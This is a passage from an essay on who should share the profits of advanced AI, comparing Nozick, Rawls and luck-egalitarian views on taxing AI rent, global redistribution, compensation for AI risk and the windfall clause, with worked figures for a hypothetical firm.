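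We can use the firm's revenue to see who else a levy would reach. Its subscribers pay $3.6 trillion a year, and the service costs $0.6 trillion to run. Suppose $0.1 trillion of that cost is wages.

| Part of the revenue | $ trillion a year | Who receives it | Left after a full levy on rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 0.1 | Staff who run the service | 0.1 |
| Other running costs | 0.5 | Suppliers of power, chips and buildings | 0.5 |
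| Return that investors needed | 0.4 | Shareholders | 0.4 |
| Rent | 2.6 | Shareholders | 0 |

The levy takes nothing from wages and leaves savers the return that persuaded them to invest, but it does affect researchers who took shares in place of some of their pay. Suppose the staff gave up $100 billion of pay for a tenth of the shares, the same price the investors paid. Without the levy they would get $300 billion a year, and with it $40 billion. At the firm's original odds, $40 billion would have been just enough to make the exchange worthwhile, so knowing about the levy would not have changed their decision.

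Nozick would say that it doesn't matter what the staff would have settled for. But his argument then rests on the right to keep the proceeds of a sale, which Fried disputed, and the labor that went into the model doesn't strengthen it. The labor argument would also support claims that the owners may not want to recognize, because the model contains the work of authors whose books the firm used without permission and who never signed anything over.

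### Is AI more like oil or land?

People who want the public to share in AI profits often compare AI to a natural resource such as oil or land. The comparison matters because Nozick's theory gives the maker of a thing a strong claim to it, and nobody has a maker's claim to natural resources.

| | Talent | Trained model | Oil | Land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who made it? | Nature, parents and the person | A firm, using other people's research and writing | Nobody | Nobody |
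| Can anyone copy it? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Can it leave the country? | Yes, with the person | Yes, very quickly | Only after pumping | No |
| Does use exhaust it? | No | No, but better models replace it | Yes | Usually not |
| Would a heavy tax, known in advance, reduce the supply? | Perhaps, if fewer people train | Yes, if it cuts into the return investors need | Yes, if it discourages exploration | No |

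Norway can tax its oil heavily partly because a company can't move an oil field abroad to avoid the tax. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out that foreign oil companies had to make contracts with governments to reach the oil, whereas AI companies present themselves as helping each country develop its own AI. A government with oil can refuse to let a company drill, but a government that wants AI is usually the buyer. The paper warns that this arrangement can hide what AI companies take out of the countries they sell to.

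*Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) argues that oil funds are also a poor guide to owning shares in AI companies. Technology companies pay small dividends and reinvest most of their profits, so a government that owned shares would have to sell some to get money to spend. This is a good objection to relying on dividends, but a tax on profits would bring in cash whether or not the companies paid dividends.

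*Position* (2026), which favors taxing the text and images that AI systems produce, argues that governments living on oil money have less reason to look after their citizens because they don't need their citizens' work, and that governments living on AI revenue could end up the same way. The paper overstates the evidence when it says that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, and oil-rich Norway has avoided the problem. Still, a government that got most of its money from the sample firm might listen to the firm more than to its voters. That risk is a reason to strengthen democratic institutions before the money arrives, but it doesn't justify letting the owners keep the money.

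Land is the best case for taxing rent, because a tax can't reduce the amount of land. Korinek and Lockwood list other things that AI may make valuable and that people can't easily produce, including radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites, deposits of rare earths and some unique datasets. They warn governments not to confuse these with things that are only temporarily scarce. People may find more rare earths, for example, and taxing them as if the shortage were permanent would discourage people from ending it.

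Models and chips both belong in the temporary group, since rivals can train other models and companies can build more chip factories. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) nevertheless predicts that computing hardware and robots will become the main limit on growth, and that their share of income will gradually rise toward 100%. It concludes that only policies aimed at the ownership of this hardware, or the rents from it, will reduce inequality. If that forecast is right, or if Korinek and Stiglitz are right about land, the model's developer may be the wrong company to tax. Suppose a chip shortage raised the sample firm's costs by $1.6 trillion a year. Its rent would fall from $2.6 trillion to $1 trillion, and a levy on AI developers alone would not reach the $1.6 trillion going to chip owners.

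Supporters of land taxes also turn Nozick's argument about forced labor against landowners. They say that if taxing wages is like forced labor, so is charging people rent for land they can't live without and nobody made. This argument does not yet work against the sample firm, because its customers can live without a subscription. It would be much more persuasive if people needed the firm's AI to find work, see a doctor or deal with the government.

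### Do makers own what they make?

Owners of AI companies may prefer the simpler argument that they own the model because they made it. Susan Moller Okin tested this idea in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989) by applying it to children.

Andersson (2007), in *An Alleged Contradiction in Nozick's Entitlement Theory*, sets out Okin's argument that, on Nozick's theory, people own themselves, and so own their labor and what they produce with it. A woman who is given sperm, or buys it, can make a baby using only her own body and its nourishment, so she would own the baby. Since everyone was once somebody's baby, nobody would start out owning themselves, although the theory assumes they do.

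Andersson doesn't think this is a strict contradiction, because Nozick ties rights to the ability to shape one's life by an overall plan, which babies lack. But she thinks there is a stronger version of the objection. Fathers usually count as makers too, and an employer doesn't lose a product just because time has passed. So parents might own their children for life, which is repugnant even if it is consistent.

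Locke argued that parents don't own their children because they don't really make them, since a maker must understand and control the whole process. By that test, AI developers don't make their models either, because they choose the data and the training method but can't explain in detail how a finished model does what it does. Nozick noted that the test would also stop farmers from owning their crops. Andersson suggests that people make something in the relevant sense when they impose a plan on it. Developers easily pass that test, but so do parents who planned to have a child.

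Another answer is that nobody can own a person, whoever made them. Andersson defends a version of this, arguing that infants own themselves because they have the potential to become moral agents. Hicks (2015), in *On Okin's critique of libertarianism*, replies that libertarians can avoid Okin's conclusion only by requiring an involuntary transfer of property. If a mother's labor gave her title to her child and that title later passed to the child, she would lose her property without agreeing to it. Many libertarians oppose taxes because they also take property without the owner's consent.

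Steiner's solution is that parents use genetic information they didn't make but inherited from earlier creatures, so their rights over the child are limited and end when the child grows up.

This doesn't rule out a company owning software, since a model is not a child. But the replies that count parents as makers all accept that making something may not be enough to own it, or to own it forever. Steiner limits the parents' rights because a child has an ingredient that nobody made, and the sample firm's model has such ingredients too. The owners need a better reason than having made the model, and their strongest one is that they bought its parts from people who agreed to sell.

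### Models with claims of their own

The comparison with children becomes more direct if an AI system could itself be a person. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that this is possible on Rawls's later account, which counts as a person anyone with a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue their own idea of a good life. They think a system could have both without feelings. They do not believe that today's systems qualify, or that future ones will by accident. If a developer did build such a system, a tax on its work would fall on a person, and a firm that claimed to own it would look like a slaveholder.

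Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't want to give artificial persons exactly the same rights as people, because such a system could copy itself and then merge the copies. They ask how many votes it should have, and the difference principle raises a similar question about money. If an AI system with no income made 900 million copies of itself and every copy counted, the $26,000 a year that each of the country's 100 million poorest people could receive from the firm's rent would fall to $2,600. Korinek and Lockwood model an economy in which an AI entity owns all the capital, but they avoid the issue by giving the entity's interests no weight. Their best tax takes about 4% a year of what the entity has left after its own spending, and the rate is that low only because people benefit if the capital keeps growing. If the entity were a person in Rawls's sense, a just government would have to consider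 its claims too.

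## Citizens or everyone: who shares in the gains

Counting more human beings would shrink each person's share of the rent, just as counting artificial persons would. Earlier examples gave the sample firm's $2.6 trillion a year to the 100 million poorest people in its own country. The table shows what people in other groups would get if they shared it equally.

| Who shares the rent | Number of people | Share per person per year |
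|---|---|---|
| The poorest people in the firm's country | 100 million | $26,000 |
| Everyone in the firm's country | 340 million | $7,650 |
| People worldwide living on less than $3 a day | 800 million | $3,250 |
| Everyone in the world | 8 billion | $325 |

If a country kept the rent, each citizen would get $7,650 a year, about 24 times the $325 each person would get if it were shared with the world. But one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh 2026, *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*). An extra $325 would raise an income of $3 a day by 30%, while $7,650 would raise a $60,000 income by only 13%.

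The harm from AI could also spread much further than the profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) warns that most of the benefits could go to the shareholders of a few firms, while poor countries lose the chance to grow by supplying cheap industrial labor. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adds that poorer countries may face less automation at first, but also have less of the infrastructure needed to gain from AI. Taxes do little to close this gap, because governments spend them mainly on their own citizens.

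### Rawls and the duty of assistance

Rawls wrote the difference principle for a single society. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he reruns the original position with representatives of whole peoples instead of individuals to work out how societies should treat one another. The representatives accept a duty to help "burdened societies," which lack the political traditions, skills or resources to govern themselves well, but they don't adopt a difference principle for the world.

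This duty ends once a society has a liberal government, or at least one that respects human rights and consults its people, even if the society is still fairly poor. Rawls also doubts that money alone achieves much. He thinks a people's wealth depends mainly on its political culture, and notes that Japan has done well with few natural resources while Argentina has struggled despite having many.

Rawls defends the cutoff with an example of two equally rich and well-governed countries. One saves more and industrializes, while the other prefers a more leisurely, pastoral life. Decades later the first is twice as rich. He thinks it would be unacceptable to tax the first country to pay the second, but a global principle of equality with no cutoff would require it.

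Suppose two countries are both just internally, but the poorest people in one are much poorer than the poorest in the other. A transfer could help the poorer group without making either country unjust. Rawls accepts that, under his theory, it doesn't matter whether anyone makes this transfer. The sample firm's country could therefore give $26,000 a year to each of its own poorest people and nothing to a poorer neighbor that governs itself well.

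Rawls's example fits AI badly, because the pastoral country chose its way of life. A country that planned to industrialize, and then lost its customers to automated factories abroad, made no such choice. He also lists industriousness among the causes of a people's wealth, but if machines did most of the work, a hardworking people that owned no machines could stay poor. Some countries might then be unable to pay for courts and schools without a steady income from outside, in which case Rawls's own duty of assistance would require long-term payments.

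### Extending Rawls across borders

The philosophers Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge accept much of Rawls's reasoning but argue that it also applies across borders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice*, many commentators find Rawls inconsistent because they consider citizenship as morally arbitrary as class. In *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, Pogge (1994) observes that being born in Kansas rather than Iowa hardly matters, but being born Mexican rather than American matters a great deal.

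Beitz argues that even if countries did not trade, those with plentiful natural resources would owe something to those without, so that every society could meet its people's basic needs. Once countries trade, he thinks they are cooperating on a global scale, so something like the difference principle should apply to the whole world.

The sample firm is an extreme case of trade. Suppose 200 million of its three billion subscribers live in its own country. The other 2.8 billion provide about $2.4 trillion of the rent, so if the country taxed the rent and spent the revenue only on its citizens, almost all the money would come from abroad. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable* (2025) also denies that the country hosting or taxing a leading AI firm has the only legitimate claim to its profits. One remedy it lists is for countries to tax the income at its source. A country with 50 million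 subscribers could collect up to $43 billion a year this way, but one too poor to have many subscribers would collect very little.

Responding to a lecture that Rawls later expanded into his book, Pogge argues that Rawls's own method leads to sharing between countries. If each people cares even slightly about its standard of living, its representative would vote for some redistribution, because the representative doesn't know whether the country is rich or poor, and extra income matters more to a poor country than the same loss does to a rich one. To avoid this result, Rawls has to assume that peoples have no interest in income beyond what just institutions require. Pogge finds this assumption implausible, and it fits oddly with Rawls's domestic theory, in which everyone wants more income.

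Pogge's remedy is a global resources tax, which he also calls a global resources dividend. Each country would keep control of its natural resources but pay a charge on any it extracted, and on some pollution. He suggested raising up to 1% of world output, or about $270 billion a year in 1994. A charge of $2 on a barrel of oil, which then cost about $18, would have raised a sixth of that. Governments of poor countries would receive the money as a right, and if a government stole it, aid agencies could spend it instead.

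The dividend would take very little of AI profits. In the earlier example, the sample firm's service used $60 billion a year of land, minerals and energy. At the rate Pogge suggested for oil, a dividend on those resources would raise less than $7 billion, or 0.3% of the firm's rent. One percent of the example's $150 trillion world economy is $1.5 trillion, and governments could raise that much from AI only by taxing the rent itself. Beitz's argument from trade could justify such a tax, but an argument from natural resources could not.

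Rawls replied by asking whether Pogge's dividend has a cutoff. If it stops once people's basic needs are met and their society can stand on its own, he thought it might differ from his duty of assistance mostly in practical details. According to slides from the Oxford Philosophical Society, Pogge responds that global economic institutions help to keep poor countries poor, whatever their political culture, and Beitz responds that the story of the two countries wrongly treats a people as an individual. Beitz seems right, because a person who chooses leisure lives with the result, but a child born in the pastoral country inherits a choice that other people made.

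### Birthplace as brute luck

Luck egalitarians usually reach a global conclusion more directly, because nobody chooses where to be born and birthplace is therefore brute luck. Dworkin is an exception, since he treated equality mainly as something a government owes its own citizens. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before age five as one born in a high-income country. They conclude that everyone has a claim to benefit from advanced technology, although its developers may deserve a larger share.

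Critics can agree that this is unfair and still deny that anyone has a duty to fix it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that unfairness is only one of several reasons to share the gains. They also argue that the rules of the world economy shape people's lives without their consent, and that developers have unusual power to help.

Sharing the gains globally would be hard on workers in rich countries. A translator whose income has fallen from $60,000 to $20,000 still earns 18 times as much as someone on $3 a day. If the 800 million people living on less than that shared the whole rent, each would have at most about $4,350 a year, still far less than the translator. A strict luck egalitarian, or someone who applied the difference principle globally, would therefore send all the money abroad. An elected government is unlikely to do this while its own voters are losing their jobs.

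Enough growth would ease the conflict. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to about $6 quadrillion, 5% of it would give everyone an income of $40,000. By contrast, 5% of the $150 trillion world economy in the sample firm example would give each person less than $940. They argue that in the much richer world, whether the winners give anything matters more than whether they give 1% or 10%.

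### Nozick's rights at home and abroad

Nozick's theory treats foreigners and citizens alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held in his later work that any society may compel people only to respect one another's negative rights, such as the right not to be attacked. Neither poor citizens nor poor foreigners therefore have a claim to the sample firm's rent. Someone who opposes foreign aid on Nozick's grounds must also oppose welfare payments at home.

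Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give the example of the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London who developed forceps in the early 1600s that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. The family kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business. By Nozick's rules they wronged nobody, for the same reason that the medical researcher with the new drug wronged nobody. Volvo, by contrast, let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt for free after one of its engineers invented it in 1959. Nozick would count that as a gift that nobody could have demanded.

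Nozick's principle of rectification also applies across borders. If the firm copied books without permission, it owes foreign authors as much as domestic ones. Older wrongs matter too, because conquest, slavery and colonialism helped decide which countries are rich today. Nozick's rule of thumb for old injustices, applied worldwide, would require payments to the poorest people in former colonies. The firm would owe only part of this, along with everyone else whose wealth comes from the same wrongs.

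### The argument from risk

Besides their case for insurance against an uncertain future, Bostrom and colleagues argue that the girl in Azerbaijan has a claim to a share because of the risk she bears. This argument doesn't depend on how poor anyone is, or on any general theory of fair shares. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Building superintelligent AI exposes everyone alive to some risk of death, including people who took no part in it and never agreed to it.
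2. Those who impose a serious risk on others without their consent owe them compensation.
3. If the worst happens, nobody can pay, because the victims will be dead.
4. The developers must therefore pay if things go well.
5. So if AI succeeds, everyone it put at risk should get part of the benefit.

Opponents are most likely to dispute the second premise. Bostrom and colleagues base it on ordinary norms of fairness and offer it as a consideration for policymakers, not a strict rule. They also warn that charging people for the risks they create, while ignoring the benefits they spread, could discourage useful experiments. A vaccine trial, for instance, may endanger a few people and save many others who pay nothing for it.

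### Whether Nozick could accept it

Nozick takes up similar questions in a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, including why people may not do whatever they like to others as long as they pay for the damage. One of his answers is that some acts frighten people even when compensation is promised. Suppose a stranger tells you that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does. You would probably spend the month afraid, even if you thought $2,000 would fully make up for the injury. Nozick concludes that a society may forbid such acts even if every victim would be compensated.

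Nozick's other answer concerns who gets the gains. "Full compensation" leaves the victim no worse off, so whoever imposed the harm keeps all the benefit. "Market compensation" is what the victim would have accepted in a negotiation beforehand, and is usually higher.

Risk is harder for Nozick, because his theory has no obvious threshold at which a risk violates someone's rights. Stealing a penny does, but if every tiny chance of harm did too, nobody could drive a car. He considers banning a risky act, making whoever does it compensate anyone harmed, or making them compensate everyone exposed. Compensating only the people harmed is usually far simpler. But he suggests that when the risk is death, which money may not make up for, compensating everyone exposed may be the next best thing.

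This is very close to the second premise. A libertarian could therefore accept the argument from risk and still reject all taxes meant to benefit the poor, since the payment would settle a debt rather than redistribute wealth.

Nozick also discusses the legal scholar Charles Fried's idea that people might let one another impose normal risks, as drivers do, because everyone gains the same freedom. This doesn't do much to justify the risks AI developers impose, because the girl in Azerbaijan imposes no comparable risk on them and so would get nothing in return for accepting theirs.

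Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, calls Nozick's solution for risky acts "radically mistaken." Nozick's chapter on risk is also part of his attempt to show that a minimal state is legitimate. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren 2026) argues that this attempt fails at every step.

### What the risk would cost

The amount owed depends on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose a person would accept $1 for a one-in-a-million chance of death, and proportionally more for a greater risk.

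| Risk of death to each person | Owed to each person, once | Total for 8 billion people | How long the firm's rent would take to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 | $8 billion | About a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 | $800 billion | About 4 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $8 trillion | About 3 years |
| 1 in 100 | $10,000 | $80 trillion | About 31 years |

A firm that ran the same risk and earned nothing would owe just as much, so the argument supports a payment to everyone but not a claim to any particular share of the rent.

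Profit matters again if the firm owes market compensation. At a risk of one in 10,000, full compensation is $100, or about $10 a year at a 10% return. The firm could pay each person up to $325 a year before using up its rent. If it had needed everyone's consent, the firm and the people at risk would have settled on a payment between $10 and $325 a year.

The firm may already have compensated some people. Its three billion subscribers gain an average of $3,800 a year each from the service, far more than $10. If that gain counts as compensation, the firm owes money only to the other five billion people. Paying them $100 each would cost $500 billion, less than a fifth of one year's rent.

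Poor people would probably accept less than rich people for the same risk, because they need the money more. Nozick measures compensation by what would leave each person as well off as before, so the girl in Azerbaijan might get much less than a banker in London. Paying everyone the same amount would avoid this, but it requires an idea of equality that Nozick's theory doesn't contain.

At a risk of one in 100, the debt would be $80 trillion, while the whole firm is worth only $30 trillion. Nozick doesn't think people living near a factory must compensate its owner when they stop it from using a very dangerous process. If the danger from AI were that great, the girl's best libertarian claim would be to have the project stopped, whatever share of the profits its owners offered her.

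## Whether a windfall clause follows from each theory

O'Keefe and colleagues designed the windfall clause for companies willing to promise now to give away part of any enormous profits they earn later, without waiting for a government to make them share. The clause would send money to people who need it, as Rawls and the luck egalitarians want, and the owners would agree to it freely, as Nozick insists. These points of agreement don't establish that all three theories support the clause.

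### How the clause works

Signing a windfall clause is voluntary, but the contract binds the firm afterwards. The firm owes the money to a distributor, an organization that spends it for the common good. O'Keefe and colleagues measure profits before tax against gross world product, so the thresholds rise as the world gets richer. In their illustrative scale, as with income tax brackets, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket.

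| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate | Sample firm's profit in the bracket ($ billion) | Payment ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 150 | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 1,350 | 13.5 |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 1,500 | 300 |
| Above 10% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 3,000 | 313.5 |

The sample firm would pay $313.5 billion a year, about 10% of its profit and 12% of its rent. Its owners would keep almost $2.7 trillion, more than six times what they needed.

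A windfall clause bases the payment on the size of the profit, whether or not the profit is rent, so it could in theory stop a worthwhile project. If the firm's chance of success had been one in 28, its investors would have needed $2.8 trillion a year, and the clause would have left them with less. They would still have invested at any chance better than about one in 27.

In 2020 Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only firm whose estimated profits reached the second bracket, which starts at 0.1% of gross world product. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06%. NVIDIA has since passed the threshold. Four quarters like the one it reported in November 2026 would total about $261 billion in profit, and the threshold would be only $150 billion even if the world economy were $150 trillion. If NVIDIA had signed a windfall clause, it would owe between $1 billion and $2 billion a year, less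 than 1% of its profit. No company has reached the 20% bracket.

O'Keefe and colleagues want the windfall money to help people whom AI leaves unable to find work, to spread wealth that might otherwise go to a few shareholders, and to keep society stable during the change. They also think a costly promise would strengthen the norm that companies should develop AI for everyone's benefit. Firms might gain goodwill and hire more easily. One study they cite found that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one.

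The promise costs little if success is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. If it succeeded, it would owe $488 billion every year. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the promise costs about $650 million today, around 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The sample firm had a one-in-four chance and would have started paying at once, so its promise would have cost $784 billion at the outset. Even so, the investors were paying $1 trillion for a chance worth $7.5 trillion.

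### A stopgap for Rawls

Rawls thinks people are entitled to fair shares under public rules that everyone must follow. If the law lets the sample firm's owners keep all the rent, the law is unjust, and the owners' generosity doesn't make it just. What the poorest received would depend on whether some directors had signed a contract years earlier and on whom the distributor decided to help.

The rate also looks low. If the 100 million poorest people in the firm's country shared the $313.5 billion, each would get $3,135 a year, compared with $26,000 if the government collected all the rent. Even a cautious government that let the owners keep $1 trillion, in case the odds had been worse than they seemed, could pay each of those 100 million people $20,000.

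Still, Rawls thought people have a natural duty to help bring about just arrangements that don't exist yet, as long as the burden on them isn't too great. A young AI company in a country that barely taxes economic rent could sign a windfall clause for this reason.

But the clause might make a just law less likely. O'Keefe and colleagues list a lower risk of heavy taxes and expropriation among firms' motives for signing. Suppose a tax on the sample firm's whole rent has a 50% chance of passing, and the clause pays out only if the tax fails. If signing lowers that chance by more than about seven percentage points, the poorest can expect to receive less money than if the firm had not signed.

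Cohen's argument about incentives also applies to the clause. Promising 10% would be very modest for a founder who believes in the difference principle and would do the job for far less.

### Who receives the money, and why

Luck egalitarians would first want to know who benefits. O'Keefe and colleagues leave this open, though they want distributors to be effective, accountable and legitimate, and to keep the support of the firms. The $313.5 billion could go to very different people:

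| Recipients | Number of people | Amount per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who lost $40,000 a year to AI | 7.8 million | $40,000 |
| People living on less than $3 a day | 800 million | $392 |
| Everyone in the world | 8 billion | $39 |

The workers have a good claim if they could not have foreseen or avoided the loss. O'Keefe and colleagues also stress that they would be unemployable through no fault of their own. But the poorest have a stronger claim, because they are much worse off and did not choose where they were born. An equal payment to everyone would be the hardest to defend, since part of it would go to people who had gained from AI. Such a payment would be close to the Windfall Trust, which O'Keefe and colleagues sketch and which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe as a trust for all living people.

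Cash may not be the best form of help, either. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the charity evaluator GiveWell, which found that malaria prevention and deworming did more good per dollar than cash grants. Parr's insurance buyers might want some of the money spent on retraining, if jobs were still available.

Luck egalitarians would also ask who pays. A windfall clause collects only from the company that signed it, although chip designers, landowners and AI researchers may have been just as lucky. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which workers who build AI gain the most. In that model, redistribution that leaves nobody worse off requires taxing those workers as well as profits.

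Who bears the loss also depends on when the sample firm signs the clause. If it signs before it succeeds, buyers know about the promise and pay about $3.1 trillion less for its shares, so the loss falls on the founders and early investors, whose luck was greatest. If it signs after they have sold, the loss falls on later buyers, as it would with a surprise tax.

### A promise nobody has to make

Nozick's theory does not require a firm to sign a windfall clause, but even his minimal state would enforce the contract once the firm had signed. The clause is therefore the only form of sharing that his theory endorses, apart from payments that settle a debt.

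A promise to make a gift is a difficult case for some libertarians, though. The economist Murray Rothbard argued that courts should enforce only transfers of property, so someone who merely promises a gift may change their mind. American courts are more willing to enforce such promises when the recipient is a charity. As a further safeguard, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the distributor could take on duties in return, such as publicizing the firm's generosity, which would turn the promise into an ordinary exchange.

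Directors would sign a windfall clause, but the money they promise belongs to the shareholders, some of whom may object. Nozick would presumably ask what powers the shareholders gave the directors when they bought their shares. Delaware, where many large American companies have their legal home, lets directors make reasonable gifts that serve the company's interests. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should judge a clause by its expected cost at signing, as they judge stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005 that later earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. If anyone had known the outcome, that would have been excessive pay for a company then valued at $100 million.

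Nozick would also object if firms signed a windfall clause out of fear. A director who gives away 10% to prevent the government from taking 87% is responding to a threat, and Nozick would consider the threatened tax unjust.

Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium for the first atomic bombs. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a check worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money for the colony's social welfare. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to the company's profits. If the company's rights to the uranium rested on land taken by force, then under Nozick's principle of rectification the money would be a debt to the Congolese, not a gift. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) make a similar complaint about AI in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, arguing that talking about "benefits" seems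 to deny that some of the profits come from extraction.

### Why the agreement breaks down

All three theories support the clause only if "support" is used in two senses. Nozick permits the firm to sign, but he would equally permit it to keep all the money. Rawls and the luck egalitarians think other people have a claim to some of it whether or not the firm signs.

| | Rawls | Luck egalitarians | Nozick |
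|---|---|---|---|
| How much should the firm give up? | All the rent, if that helps the poorest most | Whatever it owes to brute luck | Whatever it chooses |
| Who should get it? | The least advantaged in its society | People with bad luck, usually anywhere in the world | Anyone it chooses |
| Who should make it pay? | The government, through taxes | Usually the government | The courts, if it signed |

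Rawls and Nozick would disagree about how a windfall should be spent and taxed. O'Keefe and colleagues rely partly on a Delaware case in which a court approved a settlement that included corporate donations to a museum. If the sample firm's distributor built museums, Nozick would have no grounds to object, while Rawls would ask what the museums did for the poorest. If the government taxed the $2.3 trillion of rent left after the clause, Rawls would approve and Nozick would call it unjust.

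Some windfall clauses could be acceptable under all three theories. The firm would have to sign without being threatened, send the money to poor people whose bad luck wasn't their fault, and do nothing to prevent later taxes. A supporter of any of the three theories could work for such a firm in good conscience, although a Rawlsian would probably also campaign for a tax.

### When generosity becomes cheap

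An owner who accepts none of these theories might still sign a windfall clause, because in a world as rich as the one Bostrom and colleagues imagine, even a tiny share would do a great deal of good. They give the example of a planner who cares mostly about people's wish for cheap meat and only slightly about animals. This planner allows factory farming in a poor society but restricts it in a rich enough one, whereas a planner who doesn't care about animals at all would never restrict it.

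They call such slight generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. A windfall clause could commit owners to this generosity in advance, since they may no longer care about others once they are extremely rich.

The argument also works for owners who are unsure which theory is right. If an owner thinks Nozick is probably right but gives Rawls a one-in-ten chance, giving away a small part of a vast fortune would be a cheap way to avoid the risk of a serious wrong.

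The argument doesn't have its full force for the sample firm, whose $313.5 billion would provide only $39 a year for each person in the world. If the world economy grew to $6 quadrillion, as in Bostrom and colleagues' example, and the firm still earned 2% of it, the clause would pay each of eight billion people about $1,570. To give everyone $40,000 under the same scale, the signatories, treated as a single firm, would need profits of about 17% of the world economy. A low rate is therefore enough only if the winners' profits are a very large share of output.

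Rawls's standard is just as strict under abundance. If the rent grows fortyfold, the owners can give up forty times as much without discouraging anyone from investing.

### Why a firm might sign

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, offer a more selfish reason for a windfall clause. They adapt Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's 2016 model of a race to build AI. Each firm has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that ruins every firm.

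The firms' rivalry depends on a number called enmity, e, which measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. An enmity of 0.5 means that losing is half as bad. If all the firms know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of

Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

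Now suppose every firm promises to donate a share τ of the prize if it wins. Let d measure how bad the firms consider a donation, again compared with a disaster. Losing matters less when the winner gives much of the prize away, and the clause multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

The table shows the results when d is 0.3. The payoffs are averages that include the chance of disaster, and 1 is the value of winning safely and keeping the whole prize.

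| Share of the prize donated | Chance of disaster | Winner's payoff | Loser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10.45% (the sample firm's share) | 57% | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 32% | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 68% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Even the winner does better by giving most of the prize away, because this makes the race much safer. But the share the sample firm would give away hardly changes the risk. A clause meant to slow a dangerous race would have to require far more than the illustrative scale does.

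Bova and colleagues suggest a clause that takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a firm can't refuse to sign and still benefit from the others' restraint. They find that firms gain more from signing when the race is more dangerous, for example because it has more competitors. Firms that learn who is ahead would also usually rather keep an earlier promise than have no clause, which makes early promises more believable.

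An important exception is a leader whose advantage is large enough to guarantee safety, since it gains nothing from the clause and loses part of the prize. The sample firm would be in that position once it had succeeded. The model also assumes that a disaster hurts all firms equally and that the winner honors the clause. In practice, a single rival that refused to sign, perhaps in another country, could prevent the clause from taking effect.

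*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a related result with a model of when rival firms release powerful AI. In the model, the fear of coming second pushes firms to release it too early if the winner takes everything. Splitting the gains equally among rivals removes that pressure. The illustrative clause is much weaker than an equal split and sends the money to good causes instead of rivals.

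### Keeping the promise

A firm that owed $313.5 billion a year would have good reason to try to avoid paying. O'Keefe and colleagues respond to the most obvious ways of doing so. A clause can cover subsidiaries, so moving profits between them wouldn't help. Paying the money out as dividends first would generally be illegal, because a company must allow for its debts before it pays shareholders.

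Selling the technology to a firm that hasn't signed wouldn't avoid the clause either, since the sale price counts as profit. Suppose the sample firm sold everything for $30 trillion, all of which counted as profit. The price would be 20% of gross world product, so the clause would take about $10.2 trillion and leave the owners with $19.8 trillion. If they kept the firm and paid under the clause every year, their shares would be worth about $26.9 trillion. The owners would be more likely to avoid the clause if key staff left early to start a new company, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that some loopholes will probably remain.

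A harder problem is that the firm might be more powerful than the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving distributors shares in the firm, requiring it to pay their legal fees, and letting them use any AI that would give the firm an advantage in court. The 1% bracket should also help, since a firm that has made small payments for years can't easily claim it never meant to be bound. None of these measures would stop a firm that could ignore a judge's order, but a tax would have the same weakness.

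Competitors that don't sign could also attract investors by offering higher returns. O'Keefe and colleagues propose paying the distributor in shares and letting the firm issue new preferred shares that are first in line for profits. New investors would then get their full return, and the cost would fall on the existing owners. They admit that a clause might not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably created perverse incentives.

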